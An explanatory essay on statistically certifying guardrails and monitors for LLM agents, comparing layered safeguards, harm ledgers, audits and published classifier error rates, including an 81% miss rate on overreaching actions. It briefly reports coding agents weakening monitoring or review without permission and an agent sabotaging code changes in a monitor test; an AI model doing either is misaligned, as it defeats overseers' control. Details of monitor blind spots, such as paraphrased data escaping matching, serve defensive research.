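Adding a layer usually reduces one type of error and increases the other. If either of two alarms can end a run, misses fall and false alarms rise. In Claude Code's classifier, a second stage can overrule the first, which has the opposite effect. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's figures, the second stage cut false alarms on ordinary tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data from 1.8% to 5.7%.

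### What a different order would break

Suppose the team calibrates the judge first and adds the shield afterwards. The shield then blocks a transfer in 10% of runs, and the assistant emails the supplier to explain the delay, sometimes quoting old correspondence. No calibration run contains such an email. The distributions of runs with and without the shield can differ by a distance of 0.10, so the limit on leaks rises from 3% to 13%.

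The second alarm would cause the same problem if it warned the assistant instead of ending the run. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves that replaying logged runs gives the right result for a monitor that is silent and has no side effects until it stops the run. A monitor that warns the assistant is not silent, so the proof does not cover it. Starting the drift alarm too early is a smaller mistake, but the alarm would then compare new runs with those of an unfinished system, and finishing the system could set it off.

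### Adding an average to a high-probability guarantee

Conformal risk control would allow 14 of the same 500 runs to leak instead of six. The unsafe rate then averages just under 3% over all possible calibration sets, but 46% of those sets lead to a rate above 3%, so a team that used this threshold could not correctly claim "at most 3%, with 99% confidence".

To add the two kinds of guarantee, the team first has to turn the PAC guarantee into an average guarantee by adding δ. Suppose one judge has an average limit of 3% and another, which covers a different rule, has a limit of 2% with 99% confidence (δ = 1%). Together they guarantee an average of at most 3% + 2% + 1% = 6%, but not a limit of 5% with 99% confidence.

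An average guarantee over calibration sets gives only a weak guarantee for any particular one. By Markov's inequality, a rate that averages 3% is above 30% for at most a tenth of calibration sets, which doesn't help a team whose limit is 5%. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, makes the same distinction for chains of several models. Average guarantees for the stages add up to an average guarantee for the chain, but they don't bound the risk of the particular chain a company has trained, calibrated and deployed.

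### Adding up the failures of separate layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single guardrail can certify an agent, because the necessary facts become available at different times. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. Before the robot sets off, a user layer compares its plan with the instructions and policies. An operational layer then checks current conditions and blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and force. Each layer has a contract under which its guarantee holds with a stated probability if its assumption holds, and that guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

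The simplest way to combine the contracts is the union bound. If the layers fail in 2%, 2% and 1% of runs, at least 95% of runs are safe. The chain rule gives an exact figure,

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = p_U \cdot p_{O\mid U} \cdot p_{F\mid OU},$$

where each factor is a layer's success rate among runs in which the earlier layers succeeded. If these rates are 98%, 99% and 99.5%, then 96.5% of runs are safe.

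Another formula in the paper is wrong. It starts from the union bound and adds back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. If all three layers fail on the same 2% of runs, 98% of runs are safe. But the formula subtracts 6% for the three layers and adds back 6% for the three pairs, which guarantees that every run is safe. Li proves that subtracting every pair's overlap from the summed failure rates understates the risk whenever three or more layers can all fail together. A valid version subtracts only the overlaps of pairs that link all the layers without forming a loop. With three layers, that means two pairs, so the upper limit on failures in the example is 6% − 4% = 2%, which equals the true failure rate.

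Knowing exactly how often each pair of stages fails together is not enough to determine the total risk. Li constructs two three-stage systems in which each stage fails in half of runs and each pair of stages fails together in 27% of runs. At least one stage fails in 73% of runs in one system and 96% in the other.

Bensalem and colleagues present no experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate the probabilities from an agent's dependent steps or keep the contracts valid under drift. Their argument that checks belong at different times is convincing. It fits the email assistant, where the approved list is available before the run but the text of an email is not. The number three is less fundamental because it comes from the paper's own division of safety into three properties.

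### Auditing the finished chain

Li tested a chain with two stages. A language model first classified network traffic and then identified the variant of any attack. The test covered six models on two datasets, with both stages frozen and a 5% error limit for each. The union bound therefore gives 10% for the chain. Li compared this with two ways of using labelled audit cases, each with 95% confidence:

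| Method | Average limit on chain failures |
|---|---|
| Union bound on the stages' average guarantees | 10.0% |
| Separate audits of each stage and their overlap | 9.9% |
| Direct audit of the whole chain | 8.6% |

The direct audit used 3,500 cases on one dataset and 1,376 on the other. With only 397 and 109 cases, its average limit was 12.4%, worse than the union bound. Even with the larger audits, the limit was below 10% for only 38 of the 60 calibrated chains. An audit limit slightly above the union bound can still be more informative, because it applies to the particular chain tested, whereas the union bound holds only on average over calibration sets.

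This is a reason to finish by running the complete email assistant, with every component on, another 500 times. If at most six runs are unsafe, the binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of unsafe runs, with 99% confidence and without a separate argument for each layer. The limit still needs an allowance for drift.

Bensalem and colleagues worry that layers built on the same language model will fail together, and they suggest using different models as a partial remedy. Li's results suggest this may not help much. On the dataset where failures were clearly correlated, the correlation was 0.51 whether one model handled both stages or two different models did. Some cases were hard for every model. Such correlation helps when every layer has to succeed, because the failures fall on fewer runs, but it does harm when one layer serves as a backup for another.

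### Harm that builds up over several actions

An audit that checks actions one at a time can still miss harm. Suppose the assistant reads an employee's home address at step 6, copies it into a note at step 9 and emails the note at step 14. Reading the address and saving the note are permitted, and the email looks harmless unless the monitor connects it to step 6.

Yu and colleagues keep a ledger of privacy, financial, irreversible, social and security harms across everything the agent has executed. In their main version, the loss is 1 if any declared event happened before the monitor stopped the run, and 0 otherwise, so the five types of harm don't need separate budgets. They then apply conformal risk control to whole runs, which guarantees that the average loss is at most α.

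To score a proposed action, G-CARB selects the earlier records that connect it to a private source, for example through a shared file name or copied text. The ledger still covers the whole run. Yu and colleagues tested G-CARB on 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Without a monitor, 13.3% of the Qwen2.5 runs and 22.5% of the Qwen3 runs contained a ledger event.

A comparison monitor was calibrated on the share of executed actions that were harmful. For Qwen2.5, this share averaged only 2.7%, within the 5% limit, but 13.3% of runs contained harm. One harmful action in a run of 20 makes the share only 5%, so harm in long runs adds little to the average.

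With a 5% limit on the ledger loss, G-CARB kept harm to 3.5% of Qwen2.5 runs and 4.1% of Qwen3 runs. But it stopped about 52% of the Qwen2.5 runs and 99% of the Qwen3 runs. Choosing the same number of earlier records at random worked about as well. With random records, Qwen2.5 completed 16.8% of its tasks, compared with 43.6% when nothing stopped it.

Choosing records carefully made a difference only in artificial runs that Yu and colleagues built to test it. In one set of these runs, G-CARB stopped none of the harmless ones, while scoring the full history stopped a third of them and scoring random records stopped two thirds. This is weak evidence about real agents, because the researchers set the judge's weights by hand and gave the largest one to a path from private data to an outgoing action. The matching also relies on identifiers and exact text, so both the judge and the ledger could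 miss a paraphrased address.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) also combines certificates, with a theorem that turns three kinds of local certificate into a limit on how much disturbance a whole pipeline can tolerate, rather than on how often it fails.

The table compares what each approach proves about the combined system with what it leaves open.

| Approach | What one proof covers | What remains assumed or untested |
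|---|---|---|
| The assistant's certificate | Shield and judge together, on runs with the shield on | The drift share and the trusted records |
| Bensalem and colleagues | How the failure rates of three layers add up | Every rate in the sum |
| Li | The risk of one deployed chain, from an audit | The results for three or more stages, in practice |
| Yu and colleagues | Average harm before the monitor stops a run | The ledger's accuracy, and any warning or retry |

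The drift alarm only stands beside the rest of the assistant's certificate, because its silence doesn't prove that $d$ is at most 1%.

### Targets that are out of reach

Before calibrating anything, a team can check how many runs it will have to stop. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* derives a minimum for systems that either release an output or withhold it. Let μ be the average loss when the system releases everything, $a$ the share it releases, and α the limit on the average loss among released outputs. Withheld outputs can account for a loss of at most 1 each, so

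$$\mu \le \alpha a + (1-a), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1-a \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If 8% of the assistant's runs would leak and the team wants at most 3% of finished runs to leak, it has to stop at least 5.2% of all runs, even with a perfect judge.

A judge that can't distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones does far worse. Yu and colleagues show that it has to stop both at the same rate. To cut leaks from 8% to 3% of all runs, it has to stop 62.5% of each. Where the team ends up between these extremes depends on the quality of the judge, and a better statistical bound can't make up for a poor judge.

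In experiments with six open-weight models, the minimum explained many failures to certify. The tasks included extracting names, answering questions and classifying text, with error limits from 5% to 20%. The most powerful of three methods certified 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, and none of those 80 exceeded its limit on the test data.

On a different dataset, outputs released under the same thresholds exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adaptive thresholds did no better at any of seven step sizes. A monitor that received correctness feedback on every output, including those it withheld, stayed within the limit in all 16. The paper proves that if a system gets feedback only on the outputs it releases, and conditions can change arbitrarily, no procedure that ever releases anything can guarantee the limit at all times. Reviewers of the assistant's runs should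 therefore also label those the monitor stopped. The theorem concerns single outputs, but there is no reason to expect the problem to be easier for an agent's runs.

### A checklist for judging a certificate

Ray's proposed minimum reporting standard for runtime guardrails covers the first four points below. It overlaps with Gao's contract for alarm scores but also covers the policy and the effect of blocking. An expiry date is a natural fifth point.

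1. **Policy and trusted inputs.** The certificate should list the rules, the facts that come from records and the facts that come from a judge. It should also name who can change those records. Harm outside the listed rules is not covered, however serious it is.

2. **Operating point.** The reader needs both error rates at the threshold in use, the unit they count, and whether each limit is an average or holds with a stated confidence. The rate without a monitor belongs beside them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset. A certificate that limits this behaviour to 5% of such sessions would be true with no monitor at all.

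3. **Reruns with the intervention on.** For any monitor that does more than silently end a run, the certificate should include Ray's comparison of the same tasks with and without it, and say whether the agent can see a block.

4. **Calibration population.** The reader should know where the runs came from, who labelled them, and how many separate tasks they cover. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that certificates which treat runs as independent become too optimistic when several runs share a task. If attackers can influence what the judge reads, the certificate also needs a proven limit on how much they can raise the miss rate.

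5. **Expiry.** The certificate should name the exact versions of the agent, judge and tools, and end when any of them changes. It also needs a last date or a maximum number of runs, because users can change while the software stays the same.

Some certificates need no separate calibration set. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds a judge's classification error using the same labelled examples that trained it, which helps when labels are scarce. But the bound covers single prompt-response pairs, so a team can't use it in the budget as a miss rate for whole runs.

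### What published error rates certify

The published figures for Claude Code's classifier meet only part of this checklist. The 0.4% false alarm rate is a precise estimate for single tool calls in the traffic Anthropic examined. The rate for a run of 20 calls could be between 0.4% and 8%, depending on how the errors cluster. The 5.7% miss rate for data theft is also fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 4.3% to 7.3%, but it was measured on synthetic attempts. Neither figure bounds the share of real runs that end in harm.

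A test on different tasks gave a much worse result. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios that varied factors such as risk level and how much an action could affect. The classifier failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. Anthropic's 17% for real overeager actions came from a different population, so the two figures are compatible, but applying the 17% to the new scenarios would have badly underestimated the risk.

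Companies also publish intervention rates that don't show whether the interventions were correct. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team found that about 10% of its sessions contained a denial. Those denials could all have been correct or all false alarms. Anthropic also reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of proposed plans. The difference suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but the low rate for individual requests could also mean that most of them are harmless.

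OpenAI said it cannot yet confidently measure how often its agent monitor misses misbehaviour in varied real traffic, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. One of its monitors performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but that result does not certify the monitor's performance on other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several controls.

### Testing a certificate with a few chosen cases

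An outside auditor can rarely label 500 runs and will want to check the cases where failures seem most likely. Choosing cases this way makes ordinary error rates meaningless. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this with a betting test that stays valid when the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results and stops at any time.

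The test can reject the claim that a system meets its target in every group of requests above a certain size. Suppose the target is at most 5% unsafe runs, and the auditor suspects a rate of 25% when the assistant replies to old email threads. The auditor draws random cases from that group and, starting with evidence of 1, multiplies it by 0.25/0.05 = 5 after each unsafe run and by 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 after each safe one. Three unsafe runs among the first ten cases bring the evidence above 20, which is enough to reject the claim with at most a 5% chance of error. The auditor can switch to another group at any point, as long as they choose it before seeing the next result.

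The assistant's certificate covers only the average over all runs, so rejecting this claim does not refute it. If replies to old threads make up 5% of runs and half of those runs are unsafe, they add 2.5 percentage points to the overall unsafe rate. But the certificate would offer little protection to a user who mostly sends such replies, and the audit would show this.

Passing an audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues add a test of the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting this claim before the auditor has used up those cases. Even a later rejection shows only that the auditor was still picking at least one group that met the target. To count as evidence that the whole system is sound, the rejection must come from a strategy that would eventually find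 any failing group that exists.

In simulations on science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak group could expose it with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with weaker strategies, fixed in advance, often passed faulty systems. Zhou and colleagues also audited a language model that extracted social information from clinical notes. The model agreed with human labels 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An auditor that learned from each result sampled the weak categories more often, without knowing what the categories were. A report that a certificate has passed an audit should therefore describe how the auditor searched, and ideally show that the same search finds planted failures.
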